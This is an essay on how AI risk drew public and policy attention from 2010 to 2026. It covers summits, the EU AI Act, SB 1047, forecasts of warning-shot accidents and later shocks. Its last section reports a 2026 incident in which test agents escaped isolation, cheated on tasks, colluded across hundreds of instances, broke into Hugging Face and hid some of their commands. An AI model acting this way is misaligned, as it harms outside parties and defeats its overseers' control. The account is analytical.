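The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park followed on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. In *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, Perrigo (2023) called the progress limited but meaningful, and noted that Sunak gave few details about the companies' promise to let governments examine models early.

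TIME reports that British officials had already asked the companies for their model weights. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. The government then worried that companies might watch its tests and adjust their models to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep records of the tests that officials ran on the companies' computers.

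By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. No government could do this two years earlier. But the institute often kept its results private and did not disclose whether a company had acted on them, so outsiders could not tell if its work had made any model safer. Legislation made less progress. Officials had begun drafting a bill by the spring of 2024, according to GZERO Media's *The UK is plotting to regulate AI*, but Sunak lost the July election before introducing one.

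### The European Union

The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use and put strict duties on risky uses such as live facial scanning. O'Brien and Boak note that it barely mentioned chatbots. A model that can write poems, computer code and medical advice fit the scheme poorly because it has no single use to classify.

National governments had noticed this problem before ChatGPT. The position they adopted in December 2022, after months of drafting, included provisions for general-purpose systems. ChatGPT made the subject much more urgent. By May 2023, negotiators in Brussels were "scrambling" to rewrite the bill, according to O'Brien and Boak. A partial draft would have required developers to disclose the copyrighted material they had used in training.

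Developers and some governments resisted EU regulation. Altman said on 25 May that OpenAI would try to comply but could "cease operating" in the EU if it failed, according to Verdict. The next day he said it had no plans to leave. In November, France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI companies to protect, argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves.

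The compromise, which became law in August 2024, has two levels of requirements. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. The law's introductory text includes the experts' worries about chemical and biological weapons and loss of human control in its list of systemic risks.

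The AI Act is the best case for measuring ChatGPT's effect on policy, because drafts survive from before and after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT did not cause the Act, which would probably have included some rules for general-purpose models anyway. But it seems unlikely that a separate tier of rules for the most powerful models would have appeared so soon if hardly anyone had been using them.

Italy was able to act faster than any of these lawmakers because it already had privacy rules and a regulator to enforce them. Its data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, after finding that OpenAI had broken those rules.

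### California's failed bill

California's SB 1047 was the bill that most directly addressed the warnings about catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the political arm of CAIS was one of its sponsors. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. The state could have sued them over "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

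Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

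Newsom's objection has some merit, since the cost of training is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Yet in the previous month he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and watermarks. California was willing to regulate harms people had already seen, but it rejected a bill about harms that experts predicted.

### The race to catch up

ChatGPT also showed companies and investors how many people wanted such a product. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in early February, a day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that month, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Anthropic and the Chinese company Baidu released chatbots in March, and Musk publicly launched his AI company in July, less than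 four months after signing the pause letter.

The *AI Index Report 2024* estimates that private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, reached $25.2 billion in 2023. That was nearly eight times the 2022 figure and nearly 200 times the initial budget of the British taskforce. Private investment in AI as a whole fell that year. On the day of the CAIS statement, the stock market value of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, briefly passed $1 trillion for the first time.

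ChatGPT's popularity caused both responses. PBS's *Watch live*, a report from the day of Harris's meeting, said it had set off a surge of investment and had also made governments think about lost jobs, trickery and disinformation. Officials worried that a machine could write like a person, while investors saw a product that millions of companies might buy. In 2022 a forecaster at MIRI had feared that an AI accident would convince governments and investors to build more of the technology, but a harmless demonstration was enough to do so.

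Some critics suspected that the warnings were good advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. That may have been true for some investors, but the race had already started with Google's "code red" and Microsoft's investment before the pause letter and the CAIS statement, and it continued after them.

Altman asked the Senate for regulation in the same month that he talked about leaving Europe. This was not necessarily hypocritical, since a company facing competition can want rules that bind its rivals and still object to the details of a particular law. Public support for regulation in 2023 was therefore a poor predictor of which bills a company would support later.

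### How officials stopped talking about risk

Technology companies and free-market groups attacked Biden's order on the day he signed it. They feared it would hold America back in a global race, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who wanted lighter rules, complained that "dystopian narratives" were driving AI policy. He preferred to deal with problems as they appeared, according to Mahoning Matters' *'Ambitious' plan to regulate AI is unveiled by Biden* (2023).

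The Republican Party's 2024 election platform promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The next day he announced Stargate at the White House with Altman. Stargate was a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years.

The third summit in the series that began at Bletchley took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The change was obvious from the name the French hosts gave it, the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he wanted to talk about opportunity. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text was too vague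 about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

Later that week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although Fortune (2025) notes that the institute had earlier invited grant applications on such social harms. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had always focused on security. Britain therefore kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks, and dropped part of what critics of extinction talk had wanted governments to work on.

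Neither the public nor politicians lost interest in AI after 2023, but officials changed what they hoped to get from it. In Pew's surveys, Americans were about as worried about AI in June 2025 as they had been in mid-2023. The *AI Index Report 2025* found that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries rose another 21 percent in 2024. Downs's issue-attention cycle, with alarm in 2023, discovery of the costs in 2024 and boredom by 2025, is therefore a poor fit for this period.

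Downs's third stage partly fits, because politicians learned that caution might make them lose investment and a lead over China. But the biggest reversal came from an election in which AI was a minor issue. Harris had helped make Biden's AI policy, and if she had won, the order would probably have survived. One change of president is weak evidence for a general law about public attention.

### What survived

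The fate of each measure by the end of February 2025 depended heavily on who had the power to undo it.

| Measure | Who could end it | Position at the end of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | A new president, alone | Revoked |
| Voluntary commitments to the White House | Each company | Still public, with no enforcement |
| US AI Safety Institute | The administration | Open, with an uncertain future |
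| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | Open, with a narrower task |
| EU AI Act | The EU's lawmakers, by passing another law | In force, with its first bans in effect and its general-purpose rules due in August |
| Company safety frameworks | Each company | In place at the leading laboratories |

Peters and Hogwood had found that organisations founded at the height of public concern tend to outlast it, and the two institutes are further examples. TIME put the British institute's budget at about ten times that of the American one. The American institute worked in mouldy offices and obtained early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only in August 2024. The Trump administration kept it but later took "safety" out of its name too.

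In a company safety framework, a developer lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger protection if a model acquires one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, when the British government was asking companies to set out their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks before the Paris meeting, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in February 2025. The deadline worked for those three even though the Paris meeting no longer focused on AI safety. But each company writes its own framework, judges whether it has kept its promises and can change those promises when a competitor gets ahead.

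Sunak's proposal for an international panel of experts led to the *International AI Safety Report*. About 100 specialists, led by Bengio, wrote it and published it in January 2025 for the governments about to meet in Paris.

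## Why these events worked when earlier ones had not

AI systems had impressed people before ChatGPT, and famous people had said that AI might be dangerous before Hinton and Bengio did. Between 2010 and mid-2022, automated systems lost large sums of money, posted racist messages and killed a pedestrian. Others beat a champion at Go, wrote readable essays and produced pictures on request. None of this caused a lasting jump in public attention, except arguably in East Asia. These earlier events are a useful comparison group, because an explanation of 2023 is incomplete if it applies equally well to an event that most people soon forgot.

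Attention to AI was already growing in those years. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) tracked the share of *New York Times* articles that discussed AI from 1986 to 2016, and found a low in 1995 and a steep rise from late 2009. In most of the studies that Ryazanov and colleagues review, the rise starts between 2014 and 2016. One of them found that about 40 percent of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came in 2018. Another found that coverage in leading newspapers and technology magazines fell after 2018. The earlier events may have contributed to this gradual growth, but nobody has attributed it to any one of them.

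*Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) offers some evidence that the later surge was different in kind. It reduces monthly American searches for 20 AI terms to a few underlying patterns, and the second most important one separates the surge in searches about generative AI and its regulation from earlier periods. The choice of terms partly explains this separation, since the list includes generative AI terms that few people had reason to look up before 2022.

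### Accidents

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out about $1 trillion, and regained much of the loss before the market closed. Rooney (2010), in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, explains that a large investor had used a program to sell futures contracts, which are bets on future share prices. The program sold more whenever trading volume rose. Buyers soon disappeared, and the fall spread from futures to shares.

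This "flash crash" drew a lot of attention and a quick response. Five weeks later the SEC (2010), the American stock market regulator, approved rules that pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10 percent within five minutes. In May 2012 the SEC approved a further safeguard, described in its *Investor Bulletin*. But officials treated the crash as a fault in the stock market. The chairman of a congressional subcommittee on capital markets wanted to rein in high-speed trading algorithms, yet hardly anybody called the selling program AI, and it had followed a fairly simple rule.

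Knight Capital, a trading firm, had a more ordinary software fault. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had left a disused function in its order software and had broken that function in 2005 by moving some code. A faulty update in July 2012 brought the function back into use. On the morning of 1 August, the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes when it had 212 to fill, and the firm lost over $460 million. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty under a rule the SEC had adopted in 2010.

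Tay, a chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, was much easier to recognise as AI. Anyone could talk to it, and users soon got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages. Microsoft withdrew it within a day and apologised. Newspapers around the world covered the story, mostly as an embarrassment for Microsoft. The incident led to no new law, and by the end of the year Microsoft had launched another chatbot that avoided controversial subjects.

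An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a street. The automated driving system was on, with a safety driver at the wheel. Uber suspended its tests, and Arizona's governor barred the company from testing in the state. The accident probably raised concern about self-driving cars rather than about AI in general. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, and was still 71 percent a year later.

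The National Transportation Safety Board took 20 months to reach a conclusion about Uber's fatal 2018 crash. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that the board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. The board also criticised Uber's safety culture and the lack of federal standards. According to ETSC's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019), the board asked the government to review automated cars before companies tested them on public roads. The government never made such a review compulsory, although in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes.

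The flash crash, Knight's loss and the Tempe crash all happened in fields that already had a regulator or an investigator, and officials dealt with them as problems in those fields. The response to the flash crash was quick and specific, and may have prevented a repeat, but the public learned nothing about AI from it. These accidents also had to be explained, whereas people could see what ChatGPT could do without an investigation. Regulators took almost five months to publish *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and by then the news was covering other things. When an automated system does harm, there is usually also a careless person or a badly run company to blame.

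### Demonstrations

AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. The match was a big science story in the West for a week or two, but it had a stronger effect in East Asia, where Go has a much larger following. Within days South Korea's government announced plans to spend about 1 trillion won, or roughly $860 million, on AI over five years. In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* that Lee's defeat had made a profound impression on politicians there.

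AlphaGo is good evidence that a harmless demonstration could influence governments years before ChatGPT, although both governments might have spent more on AI anyway. But it encouraged them to build AI faster, and it had the most effect on people who already knew how hard Go was.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, and said it would hold back the full version because people might use it for spam and fake news. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of looking for publicity. The company released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode changed how some researchers thought about publishing dangerous work, but the public soon lost interest.

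GPT-3 followed in June 2020. *The Guardian* printed an essay it had written, and programmers shared examples of what it could do. Altman himself thought the hype was "way too much". At first, only people OpenAI approved from a waiting list could use the model. The company dropped the list in November 2021, but GPT-3 still looked like a tool for programmers, and people had to work out how to phrase a request to get a useful completion.

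The image generators of 2022 were far easier to enjoy. Craiyon was free and became a source of internet jokes that June, Stable Diffusion came out in August, and DALL·E dropped its waiting list in September. A picture made with Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, which infuriated many artists. Some artists later sued the companies for training models on their work. Their concern was real, but it was about livelihoods and copyright.

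Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) collected tweets in 14 languages from June 2020 to 2 May 2023 for *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, and removed bots and other noise. About 371,000 of the remaining tweets were about GPT-3, just under 2 million were about the study's five image generators combined, and 4.4 million were about ChatGPT, which had been available for only five months. ChatGPT averaged about 28,600 tweets a day, compared with roughly 350 a day for GPT-3 over almost three years. The real gap is probably wider, because some of the tweets about GPT-3 and the image generators were posted after ChatGPT's release and may have been prompted partly by its fame.

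The tools also seem to have reached different people. In 11 of the 14 languages, tweets about image generators were more positive than ordinary tweets, but tweets about chatbots were more positive in only two. Murayama and colleagues suggest that most of the talk about image generators came from enthusiasts, while ChatGPT reached people who worried about their jobs. We can't tell from their Twitter data whether the same people would have worried about image generators if they had paid more attention to them.

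### Warnings

In October 2014 Elon Musk said that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In January 2015 both men signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, along with Stuart Russell, the founders of DeepMind and, eventually, thousands of others. The letter was mild. It called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and mentioned "potential pitfalls".

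These warnings made headlines around the world, but other researchers soon played them down. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In October 2016 a White House report on the future of AI concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little impact on current policy.

The early warnings had some effect on people who were already interested. Musk gave $10 million for safety research, and in December 2015 he and Altman helped found OpenAI, partly because they worried about who would control advanced AI. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, so its founding may have been the most important result of the early warnings.

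In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told *The Washington Post* that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and published conversations with it as evidence. Google said its experts had reviewed the claim and the evidence did not support it. It dismissed him the following month. Most AI researchers who commented agreed with Google. The public could not try LaMDA, so people could judge the claim only from transcripts that Lemoine had edited.

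Lemoine's story went around the world, but AI still got relatively little news coverage. In the six months before ChatGPT's release, starting on 31 May 2022, the 18 news sites studied by Ryazanov and colleagues averaged only about seven articles each a month about AI, less than a sixth of the rate after the release. Those six months included both Lemoine's claim and the busiest period for image generators.

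### Testing the explanations

The table compares the events on features that might explain why ChatGPT and the later warnings worked.

| Event | Could the public use it? | Was it good for many tasks? | Did people see it as AI? | Did AI experts publicly warn of danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash and Knight Capital | No | No | Hardly | No |
| Tay | Yes, for a day | No | Yes | No |
| Tempe crash | No | No | Partly | No |
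| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-2 | Small version at first | To some extent | Yes | Yes, of misuse |
| GPT-3 | After a wait | Yes | Yes | A few |
| Image generators, 2022 | Yes | Pictures only | Yes | A few |
| Warnings of 2014–2015 | Nothing to use | – | Yes | Yes, with many dissenters |
| Lemoine's claim | No | Yes | Yes | No, most rejected it |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly from March 2023 |

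The lack of a clear attribution to AI explains why the flash crash and Knight's loss did not make people think about AI. It does not explain what happened with Tay, AlphaGo and everything after them, because everyone knew those involved AI. Clear attribution is probably necessary for an event to suddenly draw attention to AI, but it is far from sufficient.

Personal experience is a better explanation, though an incomplete one. Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that ChatGPT let people form opinions from their own use of a technology that had been abstract to them. But hands-on use had also made earlier systems popular for a while without causing anything like the reaction to ChatGPT. Anybody on Twitter could talk to Tay, millions played with image generators, and from 2019 a free website called Talk to Transformer let visitors type a sentence and watch GPT-2 continue it.

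Tay, AlphaGo and the image generators each did one kind of thing, so perhaps people needed to see a more general system. GPT-3 counts against this explanation because it could already write essays, answer questions and produce simple computer code in 2020. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT outdid DALL·E partly because it produced text, but GPT-3 also produced text, which weakens their suggestion.

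The comparison between GPT-3 and ChatGPT is the closest this history comes to an experiment. The underlying technology was similar, but ChatGPT was free, answered plain questions and could refer back to earlier messages. This suggests that ease of use made much of the difference. But OpenAI had also improved the model, so users got better answers. GPT-3 also appeared during the first summer of the COVID-19 pandemic, when journalists and politicians were preoccupied with other problems.

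The speakers' credibility may explain why the warnings of 2023 drew more attention than those of 2015, but it can't explain the initial surge, since ChatGPT had been famous for months before Hinton and Bengio spoke out. People could easily say that Hawking, a physicist, and Musk, a businessman, didn't understand AI, but it was much harder to say this about Hinton and Bengio. This explanation is incomplete, because Russell and the founders of DeepMind, who did understand AI, also signed the 2015 letter. Hinton was also changing his mind, which reporters could treat as news.

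Warnings appear to do best when most of the audience has already used the kind of system in question, or knows somebody who has. In 2023, people reading about dangerous AI could think of ChatGPT, whereas in 2015 they had to imagine such a system, often from films. Combining a demonstration with a warning had not been enough in earlier cases. GPT-2 came with both, but attention to it soon faded. Lemoine's claim had something of both, although he was a poor witness and few experts supported him. AlphaGo's victory came only 14 months after the 2015 letter, yet the match did not start a wide public debate about extinction.

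Free access, simple conversation and many uses together fit the initial attention better than any single feature does. But this explanation may be too flexible, because anyone who knows the outcome can keep adding conditions until only ChatGPT meets them all. It also leaves out the steady supply of follow-up stories in early 2023, when Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were releasing products in quick succession. Tempe had nothing comparable after the first few weeks. However, the image generators stayed a smaller story even though several competing ones came out within a few months.

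### Scoring the forecasts

The table compares forecasts made before ChatGPT with what had happened by the end of 2023. The percentages are the forecasters' own.

| Forecast | Trigger named | Response expected | Outcome by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | None | Experts never agree that AGI is close until it arrives | Holding so far, though it became respectable to talk about extinction |
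| Maas, 2018 | Unavoidable accidents, few of them useful as warnings | People may misjudge the risk | Plausible, but attention came from elsewhere |
| Shah, 2019 | Lesser failures, including deception | Researchers find the cause and fix it | Mixed. Microsoft limited the length of Bing's conversations, which treated a symptom |
| Kokotajlo, March 2020 | Something like a failed attempt to take over the world (5%) | Over half of sceptics become much more worried | No such attempt, and too early to score |
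| His respondent, March 2020 | Ordinary failures, such as manipulative assistants | Most people see a serious problem | About half of Americans were mainly concerned, but failures had little to do with it |
| Kokotajlo, June 2020 | An impressive demonstration or a bad accident | Attention might rise, perhaps with panic or a rush to build | Right about the demonstration and the rush, but with no probability in the text |
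| Forecaster with odds by size of accident | An accident that mainly damages a reputation (95%) | A major increase in caution | Bing's threats were about this serious. The increase in caution had other causes |
| Soares's colleague at MIRI, 2022 | An accident that kills about 300 people or more (12%) | Probably no major difference, and perhaps more investment | No such accident. Investment rose after a harmless demonstration |

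The only forecast with a clear probability that had come true gave a 95 percent chance of a minor accident. The forecaster deserves little credit, because Tay had arguably met the description several years earlier.

Forecasters predicted the response better than what would cause it. Several expected people to become more worried or companies to race each other, and both happened, but they mostly expected an accident to set this off. Kokotajlo was the exception in June 2020, though he named an accident as an equal possibility.

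### Whether the accident view deserves a defence

People who expected an accident can reply that it may still come. Their forecasts had no deadlines, so nothing that happened in 2023 could refute them. That is a fair defence of the individual probabilities, but it does little to defend the forecasts as practical advice, because a person deciding in 2020 what to prepare for needed to know what would probably happen first. Someone who took the accident forecasts seriously might have planned for an investigation after a disaster, and would have been less ready to talk to reporters and ministers about a popular product.

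A better defence of these forecasters is that most of them were thinking about the last warning before a catastrophe, and ChatGPT was nowhere near powerful enough to cause one. A demonstration could attract general attention first, and an accident could convince the remaining sceptics years later. This defence doesn't apply to anyone who expected the public and governments to ignore AI in the meantime.

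Bing's chatbot is the best example of an accident that fits. It plainly misbehaved, and journalists reported its threats at length. But people also found it funny, because it threatened a student it had no power to harm, which made it look like a faulty product. Murayama and colleagues count only about 26,000 tweets about Bing Chat, or roughly 375 a day, close to the rate for GPT-3. However, their count starts on 22 February 2023, after the most famous conversations had appeared, so it misses the most important period. Hinton did not cite the threats when he explained his worries in May 2023.

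A more serious criticism of the accident view, that it wrongly assumed people would have to see harm before they became concerned, applies only to some forecasters. Others would have counted a deceptive model caught in a laboratory as a warning shot, and Kokotajlo's definition of the term required only that people change their minds. Hinton and Bengio changed theirs because of what AI systems could do.

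Forecasters had good reason to expect caution to come from accidents. Before 2022, the record suggested that accidents led to safety measures, as when the flash crash produced new trading rules within weeks, while demonstrations led to spending, as when AlphaGo prompted national plans to build more AI. Most forecasters overlooked that a demonstration could also lead to caution indirectly, by frightening leading experts who then frightened other people.

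People who became concerned in 2023 may also have felt that they had something to lose, even though ChatGPT had not hurt them. A copywriter could start worrying about work after seeing it write a decent advertisement, without any disaster. But that worry could have grown even if nobody had thought about extinction.

### What might have happened otherwise

Suppose OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM had existed only inside their companies by spring 2023. If Hinton had still left Google and said he was worried, newspapers would certainly have reported it, because a warning from a scientist of his standing about his own field is news. Judging by the warnings of 2014 and 2015, the story would probably have lasted a few days or weeks. Readers would have had nothing to try for themselves, and other experts would have told them the danger was far away.

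Without ChatGPT, governments would probably have done much less, since the White House was responding mainly to the chatbot. Sunak might still have taken an interest, because he relied more on the experts, but it seems unlikely that 28 countries would have come to Bletchley Park within the year to discuss systems that hardly anyone had used.

It is harder to judge what would have happened if ChatGPT had appeared and the experts had kept quiet. Attention would still have surged, as it did for almost four months before the pause letter. General concern would probably have risen too, since people had started to worry about cheating, jobs and false information. But the reactions to AlphaGo and the image generators suggest that a demonstration by itself mostly makes people think about competition and their livelihoods. Pew found almost no change in concern two weeks after ChatGPT's release, though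 that was very early.

Some people would have feared catastrophe even without the 2023 warnings, since a Monmouth poll had already found this fear among more than half of Americans that January. The warnings seem to have done less to spread the fear than to make it respectable among politicians. Without them, Sunak would have had no CAIS statement to quote, and an institute devoted to extreme risks would have been much harder to announce. Governments would probably have talked about AI nearly as much in 2023, but mainly about jobs, discrimination and deepfakes.

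Neither counterfactual is entirely realistic. GPT-4 and the popularity of chatbots helped persuade some of the experts to speak, so one cannot remove their warnings and leave everything else unchanged. The Future of Life Institute had also been organising open letters since 2015 and would probably have written another on any suitable occasion.

The events of 2022–2023 show that governments and the public can become concerned about AI without an accident. Earlier cases show that free access, a general system, famous speakers, or even a demonstration with a warning may each not be enough. But because there was only one success, nobody can tell which combination of these was needed, how much luck was involved, or whether a serious accident in 2023 would have raised even more concern.

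## Later shocks, 2025 and 2026

AI drew sudden attention several more times in 2025 and 2026. The causes were, in order, another free chatbot, a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release, and an accident much like those forecasters had described in 2020. New warnings followed, some from the heads of AI companies. The accident and the warnings led companies to pause some of their work, but by early December 2026 the US Congress had not passed a law in response.

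### DeepSeek and the race with China

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could use it free in an app, and developers could download the model itself. Within a week the app ranked first in free downloads in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for an American company up to that time.

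R1 was a demonstration trigger. It was free, conversational and useful for many tasks, features that seem to have helped ChatGPT. But people curious about chatbots had already had two years to try one. The news was that a Chinese company had caught up, apparently at low cost. DeepSeek said the final training run of R1's base model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and the price of the chips. Many investors briefly stopped believing that better AI would require ever more Nvidia hardware.

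Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Some researchers reported that it was easy to get harmful answers from R1, but this was a minor part of the coverage. Italy blocked the app over privacy, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices. In April the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules.

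Even the response to competition was inconsistent. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Americans heard more about AI that year without becoming more worried. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) found that nearly half of respondents in August had heard "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI, up from just over a third a year earlier. In Pew's surveys, the share who were mainly concerned hardly changed between August 2024 and June 2025. DeepSeek was one of many AI stories in those months, but it clearly did not raise concern the way the events of 2023 did.

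### A model the public could not try

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company said the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to several dozen organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws before other people had similar tools.

Almost nobody could see this demonstration, so most people had to take Anthropic's word for it. Sceptics accused Anthropic of seeking publicity, as some researchers had accused OpenAI over GPT-2. But banks could not safely assume that the sceptics were right. Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks to discuss the model.

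Mythos Preview drew close attention from a small number of officials and companies with the power to act, who treated it as a cybersecurity problem. The general public hardly reacted, and Pew's figure for concern was the same in June 2026 as in mid-2023. Guest's point that different measures need different audiences to be worried applies well here, because repairing software doesn't require a vote.

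ChatGPT, R1 and Mythos Preview were all harmless demonstrations, but ChatGPT led to a debate about regulation, R1 to a trade dispute, and Mythos Preview to a round of software repairs. The reactions differed partly because each surprised a different group. ChatGPT surprised ordinary people, who thought about homework and jobs. R1 surprised investors and politicians, who already thought of AI as a contest with China. Mythos Preview surprised people responsible for computer security, who had a standard procedure for dealing with newly discovered flaws.

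Who interpreted the events for the public also mattered. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio told a large audience what ChatGPT might lead to, while in January 2025 the loudest interpretations came from investors and a new president who wanted fewer rules. This explanation fits all three cases, but it would be more convincing if somebody had written it down beforehand.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that take long series of actions on a computer by themselves, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay cut off from the internet and from one another, but they got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. They obtained passwords for its live systems, some internal data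 and four private collections of code.

OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. It also let in three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. They found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

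The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, not to harm the company. Many had been set tasks that were probably impossible and had found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. According to OpenAI, the scorer it used made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because it might help the others. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers checked, an agent had disguised some of its own commands.

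The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of activity and did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the researchers' report, but they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. By its own account, a team saw them using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. An alert on 27 June led to an investigation, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, the security team closed the route the agents had been using. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way out (dates from OpenAI's technical report).

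Shah's forecast that researchers would see a lesser failure and fix its cause was only partly right. In the six weeks or so before the attack, OpenAI saw lesser failures but treated them as ordinary security faults. It looked for causes only after the attack had damaged another company. It found, for instance, that agents had become more likely to cheat in complicated ways during training, and that the training had rewarded them for it.

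Hugging Face made the incident public on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI did not know either, and it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were to blame, and said so publicly the next day.

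On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents going back to April. It reported a fourth case in September, and Meta and Google also made disclosures. The forecasters of 2020 had mostly imagined accidents that everyone would see. These accidents had been going on for months in private tests, and they drew attention only when a victim or a developer chose to publish.

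### How people described the accident

At first the break-in looked like a computer security story. OpenAI (2026) called it a "security incident" in its 21 July notice, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) presented it as the latest sign that capable models could pose cybersecurity risks. If people had kept seeing it that way, they might have treated the accident like the flash crash or Knight Capital's trading loss, as a technical fault for specialists to deal with.

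By 26 August OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. That was easier to believe after details came out in August that hundreds of agents had organised themselves, divided up the work and tried to cover their tracks. In earlier incidents, Bing's chatbot had only threatened people, and a broken trading program cannot reasonably be called disobedient. Some people still blamed the company more than the technology. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the signs OpenAI had missed.

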